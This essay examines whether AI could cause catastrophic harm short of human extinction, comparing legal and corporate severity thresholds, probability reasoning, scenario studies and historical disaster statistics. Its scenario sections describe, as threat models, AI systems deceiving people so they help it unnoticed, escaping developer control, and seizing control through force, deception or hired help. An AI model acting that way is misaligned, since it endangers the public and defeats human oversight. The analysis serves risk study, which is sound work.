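# Could AI cause great harm short of human extinction, and is a small probability enough to justify concern?

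## What counts as great harm, and the two questions at issue

Artificial intelligence (AI) covers computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing software, designing experiments or running a network. Researchers, governments and the companies that build the most capable systems disagree about how much damage AI could do, and much of their public argument concerns human extinction. Sceptics call talk of extinction speculative because it rests on a long chain of events that nobody has observed, and they say it draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. Others answer that a catastrophe need not cause extinction. If someone used an AI system to start an epidemic that killed 50 million people, it would be a catastrophe even though more than 99% of humanity would survive.

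They add that even an unlikely catastrophe can matter, because the worse a possible outcome is, the less probable it needs to be to deserve attention. The name "low-bar argument" comes from the philosopher Huw Price's phrase for this idea, "big bang, low bar".

Some philosophers object to treating catastrophes as a separate subject. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field of AI safety should include every effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, from biased software and loss of privacy to large-scale terrorism, and should judge each effort on its merits. They regard the line between "catastrophic" and "social" harms as arbitrary. Their argument is about the boundaries of a research field, so one can accept it and still sort harms by size. Looking at the largest harms separately is also useful because their frequency is harder to estimate. Investigators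 can count the victims of biased hiring software, but events that kill millions are so rare that there are few or no past cases to count.

### A scale of severity

Two of the thresholds on the scale come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have excellent records on short-range forecasting questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the survey of May and June 2026. The lower threshold in it is a *major harm event*, which is an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A single airliner crash can kill 50 people, but $100 billion in damage is on the scale of the costliest hurricanes.

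The panel's upper line is a *global catastrophe*, which kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. In a world of a little over eight billion people, that means more than 800 million deaths, some sixteen million times the lower line. COVID-19, which killed a few tens of millions at most, falls between the two lines, as do nearly all the disasters that history books call catastrophic.

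An *existential catastrophe* is harder to define. The Oxford philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, starts from the obvious candidate, the extinction of the human species, and finds it wanting. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can be the catastrophe. Nor is the species itself the point: if our descendants evolved into something else and lived well, nothing terrible would have happened. Greaves therefore amends the candidate to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth. Even this leaves out cases that would be about as bad:

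- A nuclear war or pandemic reduces the survivors to subsistence, and advanced civilisation never returns.
- A totalitarian regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most future people live badly under it.
- Climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support.

In each of these outcomes, humanity permanently loses most of what it could have had, even if it does not go extinct. The term "existential catastrophe" covers both this kind of loss and extinction.

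The size of a harm and its permanence are separate measurements. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt within a century. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might kill comparatively few people and still be existential. *Great harm short of extinction* covers both cases. It means a very large loss of life, wealth or self-government that leaves humanity in existence. The term has no sharp lower limit, but accidents with fifty victims, which societies absorb many times a year, are plainly too small to count.

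### Thresholds in law and in company policy

Lawmakers have set their lines near the bottom of this scale. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, concerns "frontier models", general-purpose AI models whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

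- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, uses the same figures and the same three kinds of conduct. It also specifies that a fall in share value is not a loss of property. This matters because bad news can reduce a large company's market value by a billion dollars in an afternoon. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois definition virtually identical to the other two.

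The agreement on 50 people is recent. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts that New York's original act set the threshold at 100 or more, and an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that an earlier version of SB 53 had "more than 100". Both legislatures halved the number and kept the billion-dollar threshold. The change looks more like a result of drafting and negotiation than the discovery of a natural boundary, which gives some support to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's suspicion of such lines.

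The companies' own policies mostly set higher thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Yet its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal obligations, uses a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident. OpenAI acknowledges there that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. When it published the newer one in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

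Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the words, for the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It gives no general figure for how much harm counts as catastrophic, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deals with statutory thresholds in separate documents. For novel biological and chemical weapons, the policy's benchmark is consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies levels of model capability at which "severe risks" may arise.

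| Where the line comes from | Harm to people | Harm in money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property |
| OpenAI, legal-compliance framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property |
| Forecasting Research Institute, major harm event | At least 50 deaths | $100 billion in damage |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions in economic damage |
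| Anthropic, novel weapons only | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No separate figure |
| Forecasting Research Institute, global catastrophe | More than 10% of living people within five years | None |

Suppose an unsupervised AI agent attacks a hospital network's computers, killing sixty patients and causing $2 billion in damage. That is a catastrophe under SB 53 and a major harm event for the LEAP panel. It is not "severe harm" in the *Preparedness Framework*, and it falls far short of a fundamental destabilization of global systems. Two people who agree on every fact about a model can therefore disagree about whether it "poses a catastrophic risk" if they use different definitions.

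The cause of the harm matters as well as its size. If a supervised AI system introduced a fault into a power grid's software and the resulting winter blackout killed 500 people, the death toll would be ten times the legal figure. But an ordinary fault is not one of the three kinds of conduct in the statutes, though the LEAP panel's definition would include the blackout.

### Harm that a death toll does not measure

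Most of these thresholds measure harm in casualties and dollars, so they miss the loss of self-government. A ruling party could use AI for surveillance and censorship over ten years until no opposition can organise. This might involve no single incident and no property damage, in which case the California definition would not apply. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also exclude risks from lawful federal government activity, which is another way self-government could be lost.

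Other documents do include political harm, but they define it loosely. OpenAI's compliance framework lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk, including election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes, but concedes that OpenAI's methods for assessing it are at an early stage. Anthropic worries that AI research could become fast enough to upset the global balance of power. The Forecasting Research Institute used the most concrete measure when it asked the LEAP panel how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian in 2040. The index currently classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian.

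Forecasters can check a count of countries, which is an advantage, but the count doesn't measure duration, which separates a bad generation from an existential catastrophe. Greaves also notes that some people doubt premature extinction would be so terrible, because they think nobody is wronged by never being born or because they give preventing suffering strong priority over creating happiness. Even they are likely to regard a permanent global tyranny as a disaster of the highest order. The case for counting lasting authoritarian rule as a great harm therefore needs fewer contested moral premises than the case for extinction does.

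### An empirical question and a decision question

People often argue about two different questions as if they were one. The *empirical question* is whether AI could credibly cause harm on this scale, by what routes, and with what probability. Experiments, records of past disasters, incidents and forecasts bear on it. The *decision question* is what people should do given the probability the evidence supports, or if the evidence doesn't support any probability. Experiments can't settle this second question, because it depends on what precautions cost, what benefits people would give up by taking them, and which rule for making decisions under uncertainty is right.

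A person's answer to one question does not determine their answer to the other. An economist might put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI at 1% this century and still oppose restrictions, because she thinks they would delay cures for diseases that are certain to kill people. An engineer might find every published scenario weak and still favour spending on safeguards, because he thinks even weak scenarios justify it when the stakes are so high. If they argue about "whether AI is dangerous", each will suspect the other of ignoring the evidence, when they really disagree about whether a small probability of catastrophe justifies action.

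A good deal of confusion also comes from words for possibility. There are at least four grades:

- *Logically possible*: the description contains no contradiction. This is a very weak claim. It is logically possible that a chess program will cause a famine.
- *Plausible*: someone can describe how it would happen. The OpenAI framework has a usable test, namely that one can identify a causal pathway from the AI capability to the severe harm. A pathway is still not a probability.
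- *Non-negligible*: the probability is high enough that a decision ought to take account of it.
- *Likely*: the event will more probably happen than not, within some stated period.

The term "non-negligible" is unclear because it mixes the two questions. Whether a chance is small enough to neglect depends on what is at stake. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of rain should not change anyone's picnic plans. But airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so the same chance of a crash on each flight would mean about ten crashes daily. Calling a risk non-negligible therefore involves both an estimate of its probability and a judgment about how much risk is tolerable. The statutory phrase "foreseeable and material" seems to combine the two in much the same way, also without specifying a number.

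People confuse the grades of probability in both directions. A writer describes a detailed scenario, which shows at most that an outcome is plausible, and readers come away believing it is likely. A critic shows that the outcome is unlikely and concludes that it is negligible, which does not follow. Confusing levels of severity makes this worse. The median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 62% probability to a major harm event by 2050, but only 5% to a global catastrophe by then, even if AI progresses rapidly. "Experts think an AI disaster is likely" is a fair summary of only the first figure.

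### Credence, expected value and uncertainty

Numbers like these are *credences*, which are people's degrees of belief in a claim, written as probabilities. Someone who looks at a dark sky and is 70% confident of rain has a credence of 0.7. That number describes her confidence, not a measured property of the clouds, and a friend beside her may reasonably say 0.5. Credences can still be better or worse. If it rains on about seven in ten of the days when she says 70%, her numbers deserve some trust.

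*Expected value* combines credences with stakes. One multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results:

$$EV = p_1v_1 + p_2v_2 + \dots + p_nv_n$$

If a bicycle worth $800 has a 5% chance of being stolen this year, the expected value is 0.05 × (−$800) + 0.95 × $0, or −$40. An owner who decides by expected value should buy a lock that reliably prevents the theft if it costs $30, but not if it costs $60. In fact the owner will lose either $800 or nothing, never $40. One of the things in dispute is whether the average is the right guide for a single event that could be irreversible.

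The idea also helps define existential catastrophe. Greaves considers defining it as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under that definition, if an AI-assisted regime seized the whole world tomorrow and looked certain to last, nobody alive could be sure that a catastrophe had occurred, since the regime might yet collapse. She leans towards a definition based on the loss of *expected* value, which would count the seizure as a catastrophe as soon as it greatly reduced the value humanity's future could reasonably be expected to have. The drawback is that this definition depends on probabilities, so it requires a choice of whose probabilities to use.

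Sometimes there may be no probabilities to use. Economists distinguish *risk*, where one can assign probabilities to the outcomes, from *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, where one can list the outcomes but not assign them probabilities. A commuter whose train was late on 30 of the last 300 mornings faces about a 10% risk of a late train. On the opening day of a new line, with a new operator and new trains, she knows the train will be either late or on time, but she has no record from which to work out the odds. She could still name a number if pressed, but people disagree about whether it would reflect any knowledge or only her willingness to answer.

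AI may present both situations at once. Analysts can count past events similar to a cyberattack on hospitals, but they have no precedent for a permanent worldwide dictatorship. If so, the probability estimates have the least evidence behind them where the possible losses are greatest, and multiplying the two will be least reliable in the cases where the result matters most.

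## Scenario studies: how AI could cause mass harm without ending humanity

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to count, so much of their work on the subject describes how one might happen. In a *scenario study*, they divide an imagined disaster into steps, from the event that starts it to the deaths or losses at the end, and look for any step that could not occur. A single impossible step rules out the scenario. If they find none, they have shown that the outcome is plausible, but not how probable it is.

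The probability of a whole scenario is the probability of its first step, multiplied by the probability of each later step given that the earlier ones have happened:

$$P(\text{scenario}) = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times \dots \times P(s_n \mid s_1, \dots, s_{n-1})$$

If a scenario requires six steps, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier steps have happened, the whole scenario has about a 53% chance. At 50% per step the chance is 1.6%, and at 10% it is one in a million. An investigator could correctly report in all three cases that no step is impossible, so that finding doesn't show how likely the scenario is. A low probability for one scenario can also be falsely reassuring, because other scenarios may lead to the same harm even if that one is ruled out.

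Engineers estimate the probability of a nuclear reactor failure by breaking it into smaller events, giving each a probability and combining them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace this method to a 1975 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The method assumes that people can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which Jackson and colleagues think fits general-purpose AI badly. They found that scenarios of AI catastrophe have grown sophisticated, but methods for giving them probabilities remain limited. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that evidence for one step in a scenario does not automatically support the rest. For instance, a demonstration that an AI system can deceive its users does not show whether it could also take over a weapons factory.

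### The RAND study of extinction

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team tried to disprove their own hypothesis, which was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society was not enough to disprove the hypothesis.

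The RAND team considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear launch, summarised in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A government might give AI a role in launch decisions, AI might deceive the people who make those decisions through political disinformation or false technical signals, or it might gain unauthorised control of the systems. But even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. People live too far apart for the explosions to reach them all, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

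A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team judged that someone probably could design a combination of pathogens with a lethality close to 100%. The difficulty would be reaching communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. To cause extinction, an AI system would have to find those people and infect them or kill them some other way. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk but did not rule it out.

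The climate scenario posed the greatest challenge to the hypothesis. If AI only accelerated ordinary global warming, people could move towards the poles. But industry can produce greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred megatons of them would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that might falsify their hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute.

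Vermeer's own summary is that extinction would be very hard for AI to bring about, but not completely out of the question. He and his colleagues concluded that an AI system would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not notice what it is doing;
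- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died.

They think a system that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

### What killing millions would take

Most of that list is unnecessary for AI to cause millions of deaths. Extinction need not be the objective. The system or a person using it might have a narrower goal, or nobody might intend any deaths. Vermeer stresses that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but smaller disasters can. A power grid can fail, or a false alarm can start a war, without anyone planning it.

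The system also would not have to outlast its human maintainers to cause mass harm. The RAND team argued that once a pandemic had killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on would almost certainly shut down, but this would happen only after those deaths.

Some routes to mass harm require deception, but an accident does not. A terrorist group with an AI adviser would have to hide its preparations from the police until the attack, but its members could do most of the hiding themselves.

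Access to the physical world is the extinction requirement that applies most to smaller harms, because something still has to release the pathogen, disable the grid or launch the missile. But people could do the physical work for an AI, and a hospital's computer network is a much easier target than enough chemical plants to make hundreds of megatons of gas in secret. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. The safeguards that keep software away from launch systems protect against the firing of one missile as well as all of them, so doubts about whether AI could get past them also apply to smaller nuclear disasters.

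The team's general reasons for doubting extinction do not apply to mass harm short of it. Humanity's numbers, dispersal and adaptability would make the last few thousand people hard to kill, but would do little to protect the people who would die first. A disease that infected one person in ten and killed one in a hundred of those infected would cause about eight million deaths, without anyone having to pursue survivors to remote islands. Sienicki and Sienicki say more generally that an argument for extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, while an argument for severe disruption can stop much earlier in the causal chain.

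Vermeer and his colleagues did not estimate how likely these smaller disasters are, and readers can't infer a probability from their work. But anyone who cites the study as evidence against AI catastrophe in general is misreading it, because it counts a nuclear war that Vermeer himself calls cataclysmic as a failed attempt at extinction if some people would survive. The mistake is easy to make because people use the word "doom" differently. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people who estimate its probability mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

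### Whether loss of control could come first

Some critics think the RAND team considered events in the wrong order, because an AI takeover could come before extinction. Conquerors usually break a population's ability to resist without killing everyone. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of almost nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam. An AI system might similarly gain control through limited force, deception or hired help. It could then cause extinction by any method and over any length of time, and the isolated villages that survive in the pandemic scenario would have no lasting protection.

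This reply finds a gap in the study, which tested direct ways of killing everyone but not a slower one after conquest. But the Dutch example is weaker than it looks. The Netherlands surrendered after five days of fighting, with a German army already deep in the country, and the occupation ended when other powers defeated Germany. An AI system would have to keep control as well as take it. Doing so over billions of people would seem to require much of RAND's list anyway: physical reach, some deception, and eventually independence from human labour.

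Loss of control over AI would also be a great harm even if it never led to extinction. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes *bounded* loss of control, which does great damage but can be contained at great cost, from *strict* loss, which is permanent. A bounded loss could disable a country's hospitals or banks for months, while a strict loss would be an existential catastrophe. The *Playbook*'s safeguards concern factors outside the AI system itself: its deployment setting, the resources it can reach and the actions people authorise.

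### Misuse, accident and concentrated power

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers into four groups: malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and "rogue" AI systems that escape human control. Much of the great harm it describes can happen without an AI system that has its own aims. People can misuse a system, a system can fail, or it can work as its owners want and give them too much power.

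AI could give people who already want to cause mass harm the ability to do it. In 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring 5,800. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the cult wanted to bring about the end of the world, an ambition far beyond its competence. They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the training and access to create new pathogens. They argue that the danger grows in proportion to the number of such people, which AI assistants could multiply.

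A calculation shows how the argument works. Suppose each person with the necessary ability has a one-in-ten-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, independently of the others. With $n$ such people, the chance of at least one attempt is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-7})^n$$

If each person who knew how to carry out a biological attack had a one-in-ten-million chance of doing so in a given year, the yearly chance of at least one attack would be 0.3% with 30,000 such people and about 26% with three million. The one-in-ten-million rate is only illustrative. The argument also assumes that newcomers are as likely to attack as trained biologists, and that lack of knowledge is what holds attackers back. If the main obstacles are materials, equipment and practical skill, an AI adviser will add much less to the risk.

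AI could cause mass harm by accident. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) points out that AI could make fewer mistakes than people and still cause larger accidents, if one failure can bring down an interconnected system. For example, a thousand hospital pharmacists will make errors on different days with different patients, but if a thousand hospitals use the same software to check doses, one faulty update can affect all of them overnight.

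The most lethal accidents might well be military. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an incident in October 1962, when US warships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its crew did not know whether war had begun. By their account, the captain and the political officer had both agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the commander of the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. A faster and more automated chain of command might leave no time for someone to intervene in this way.

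Concentration of power can ruin lives on a huge scale, even without an attack or a malfunction. A dictator usually depends on thousands of soldiers, police officers, informers and clerks, some of whom may refuse an order. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would reduce that dependence. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that rulers could use AI to make their power irreversible. Even if such a regime eventually fell, it might do great harm for generations first.

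Scenarios like these are easy to invent, so it helps to tie them to real events. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) pairs each causal pathway with a historical precedent and discusses where the comparison fails.

### When harms make one another worse

Bales's main subject is what would happen if several such harms arrived together, a situation he calls a *polycrisis*. His starting assumptions are undramatic. Many governments and companies continue to share power, change stays slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system pursues a goal without limit. On that basis he explores three claims:

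- HARMS: AI will cause several distinct kinds of damage, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, wider access to weapons, unemployment and inequality.
- INTERACTION: together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- CATASTROPHE: the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

The case for INTERACTION is that some harms can weaken society's capacity to respond to others. If automation throws many people out of work and widens inequality, unrest may weaken the government. Frequent attacks may exhaust hospitals and public agencies, as COVID-19 did in Britain at its peaks. Wealthy people with private clinics and gated estates may feel little pressure to act, and disinformation may prevent everyone else from agreeing on what is wrong. An epidemic that a functioning state would have contained could then kill far more people.

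Bales sees three ways this could lead to an existential catastrophe. A small group might acquire extreme power and keep it. Competition might lead organisations to hand more and more decisions to AI systems that serve narrow interests or pursue easily measured targets, such as economic output, until no human is really in charge. Or power-seeking AI systems might take over a society too weakened to stop them.

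Bales claims only that the model is "sufficiently plausible" to call for further exploration, not that any of this is likely. He compares his approach to NASA's practice of investigating how a space mission could go badly wrong without first proving that it will. He says he has not even established that the risk calls for mitigation. This low standard is reasonable for choosing what to study but would be too low for choosing what to ban, partly because Bales deliberately concentrates on how things might go wrong. He acknowledges that AI may strengthen cyber defences and that a dramatic accident might prompt regulation that prevents other harms, and these interactions would reduce the total harm.

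CATASTROPHE is the hardest claim to defend because it requires an existential catastrophe. Lesser disasters require only HARMS and INTERACTION. Bales finished the paper in February 2025, when he could still call the cyber capabilities of language models rudimentary. They no longer are, so HARMS at least is easier to accept now.

### Sceptics and the case for resilience

People can reject the idea that AI will cause human extinction and still accept that it might kill on a huge scale. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, takes this position. It argues that AI systems depend on humans for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep humans alive. The researchers think a fully automated economy is a long way off and that each step towards it would give people a chance to intervene. Yet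 they also write that AI could accidentally cause the deaths of many people, "potentially even millions", for example through an autonomous nuclear strike system. They think a flawed, not very intelligent system is more likely to cause such deaths than a superintelligent one. They fear that talk of extinction draws effort away from tackling surveillance, disinformation and military misuse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present a broader challenge in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they think institutions can absorb many of the shocks. A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters,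 secure operating systems and the screening of orders for dangerous materials. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. They argue that accidents mainly harm the country that was careless, which gives it a reason to be careful, and they note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that build *resilience*, the capacity of a system to deal with harm, partly because they doubt that anyone can give AI catastrophes a meaningful probability. These policies include early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, and protection for the free press and other foundations of democracy. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that if AI is a normal technology, concentration of power, mass surveillance and democratic backsliding become far more important than the catastrophes that dominate debate,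 though they think these harms are unlikely to be existential.

The argument has gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out military AI, including the kind of accident that Arkhipov prevented. Their best examples of resilience come from computing, where engineers can repair a program in days and restore lost files from a copy. An epidemic allows less time, and its deaths can't be reversed. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, takes up this weakness and treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. It also disputes the essay's predictions about how well AI would forecast and persuade.

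Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded that attackers can use AI without waiting for slow-moving organisations to adopt it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they do not expect the transition to be smooth by default, and they say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They note that defenders have recovered from such shocks before. In the early years of the internet, teenagers could bring down major websites, until software and habits improved. But they call the US government's investment in resilience underwhelming.

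Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism therefore depends on work that governments have mostly not done. It also conflicts with INTERACTION, because Bales thinks AI may weaken the capacity they rely on. Who is right depends on whether societies build defences faster than AI strains them, and that may differ between countries.

RAND researchers have used another kind of scenario to look for weaknesses in those defences. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as senior US national-security officials and recommended a response to an AI emergency. Its co-authors include Vermeer, who doubts that AI could easily cause extinction and opposes halting its development. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on a later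 exercise to propose better biological surveillance and early warning.

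## The historical record: how often large disasters happen

One way to judge the probability of such scenarios is to count how often other causes have produced disasters of the same size. Even if AI has no proper precedent, as some people object, the count shows which levels of harm the world already reaches without it.

### Death tolls since the Black Death

Raw death tolls make old disasters look small because fewer people were alive at the time. *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?* (Fabiano, 2023) therefore converts the tolls of past epidemics into shares of the world's population at the time. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) gives deaths and world population for both World Wars, from a collection of 565 conflicts since the year 1. For COVID-19, *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (Our World in Data,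 2023) uses excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. The death tolls of industrial accidents are orders of magnitude smaller.

| Disaster | Deaths | Share of people then alive |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | About 50 million in Europe, unknown elsewhere | About 10% |
| Second World War | 48–85 million | 2–4% |
| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17.5–100 million | 0.9–5% |
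| First World War | 15–18 million | About 0.9% |
| COVID-19, to November 2023 | About 27 million | 0.3% |
| Banqiao dam collapse, China, 1975 | 26,000–240,000 | Under 0.01% |
| Bhopal gas leak, India, 1984 | Several thousand to 20,000 | Under 0.001% |

Estimates of death tolls vary widely even for twentieth-century disasters. Fabiano prefers an estimate of 17.5 million deaths for the 1918 influenza, because a toll much above 25 million would require implausible assumptions about who died. Our World in Data reports 50 to 100 million.

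Only the Black Death comes close to meeting the LEAP panel's threshold for a global catastrophe. It lasted seven years, longer than the panel's five-year limit, and estimates of its death toll range from 5% to 15% of the world's population. Some slower disasters may have been as large. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the wars around China's Three Kingdoms period killed 19% of humanity, though over most of a century. Discussing a later Chinese rebellion, they warn that a lower tax census count may only reflect a loss of tax collectors. In the century after Columbus, war, slavery and imported disease reduced the Native American population from about 54 million to under 6 million, and the survivors lost their self-government.

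Smaller disasters are much more common. Since 1914, at least six have killed more than ten million people each, or about one every twenty years: the two World Wars, the 1918 influenza, the Chinese famine of 1959–1961, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19.

The damage from cyber events has so far been mostly financial. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in 2017, cost about $10 billion. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed some 8.5 million computers and, by one insurance analysis, cost large American companies $5.4 billion. Both figures exceed the billion-dollar threshold in the state laws, but they are a tenth or less of the $100 billion that would count as a major harm event.

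The risk of the largest wars may have fallen since 1945, but the lack of a third world war is weak evidence that it has, because too little time has passed. In Cirillo and Taleb's data, wars that killed at least five million people began 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by more than a century. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulates histories in which the risk of war never changes. Most of them contain a quiet period at least as long as the one after 1945, and in any given century there is a 43% chance of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

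### Why averages mislead

Half of all interstate wars since 1823 have killed fewer than about 7,900 people in battle, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025). The Second World War killed 16.6 million in battle, more than 2,000 times as many. By contrast, the tallest man on record was less than twice as tall as the average man. Wars and epidemics have a *heavy-tailed distribution*, meaning that a few huge events account for most of the losses.

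Suppose a certain kind of accident happens once a year. In 90% of years it kills 10 people, in 9.9% it kills 1,000, and in 0.1% it kills a million. The average number of deaths per year is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.099 \times 1{,}000 + 0.001 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}108$$

and the million-death accident contributes 90% of it. Now give an analyst 50 years of records. There is a 95% chance that they contain no million-death accident ($0.999^{50} \approx 0.95$), and then she will calculate an average of around 108, a tenth of the true one. Otherwise she will calculate at least 20,000, which is about 18 times too high. She has made no mistake in either case. Fifty years of data just can't give her the right answer. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) makes this point about pandemics: the mean lies so far out that observers almost never see it.

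*Global health 2050* counts at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19, all far less deadly than COVID-19. An official who averaged their death tolls in 2019 would have badly underestimated how deadly the next one could be.

Across 72 epidemics since 429 BC, Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, found an average of 4.9 million deaths but a median of only 76,000. They fitted a curve to the largest epidemics, capped it at the world's population, and concluded that the true average is nearer 7 million. Their curve is a *power law*, in which the probability of a loss of at least $x$ shrinks in proportion to a power of $x$:

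$$P(X \geq x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

The smaller $\alpha$ is, the heavier the tail. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. It defines an epidemic's intensity as the share of humanity it kills per year, and estimates $\alpha$ at 0.71. At that value, an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Given the recent rate of new outbreaks, the paper estimates that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza will occur about every 400 years, and one as intense as COVID-19 about every 59 years.

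In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues also estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity would recur in less than 12,000 years on average. This figure deserves much less trust, because no epidemic in their data came near that size. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, found that a log-normal distribution fitted the same 72 epidemics as well as the power law did. The two curves nearly coincide over the observed range, but beyond it the log-normal, though also heavy-tailed, falls faster, so estimates for larger epidemics can depend heavily on the choice of curve. The record can therefore support rough estimates for disasters that kill millions, but not for ones that kill billions.

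### No technology has come close to ending humanity

People have introduced thousands of technologies, including gunpowder, dynamite, industrial chemicals and the hydrogen bomb. Critics warned about many of them, and humanity survived them all. Fabiano judges that humanity came closest to extinction in a population collapse tens of thousands of years ago, which almost certainly had natural causes. An optimist can therefore argue that a new technology is very unlikely to wipe out humanity.

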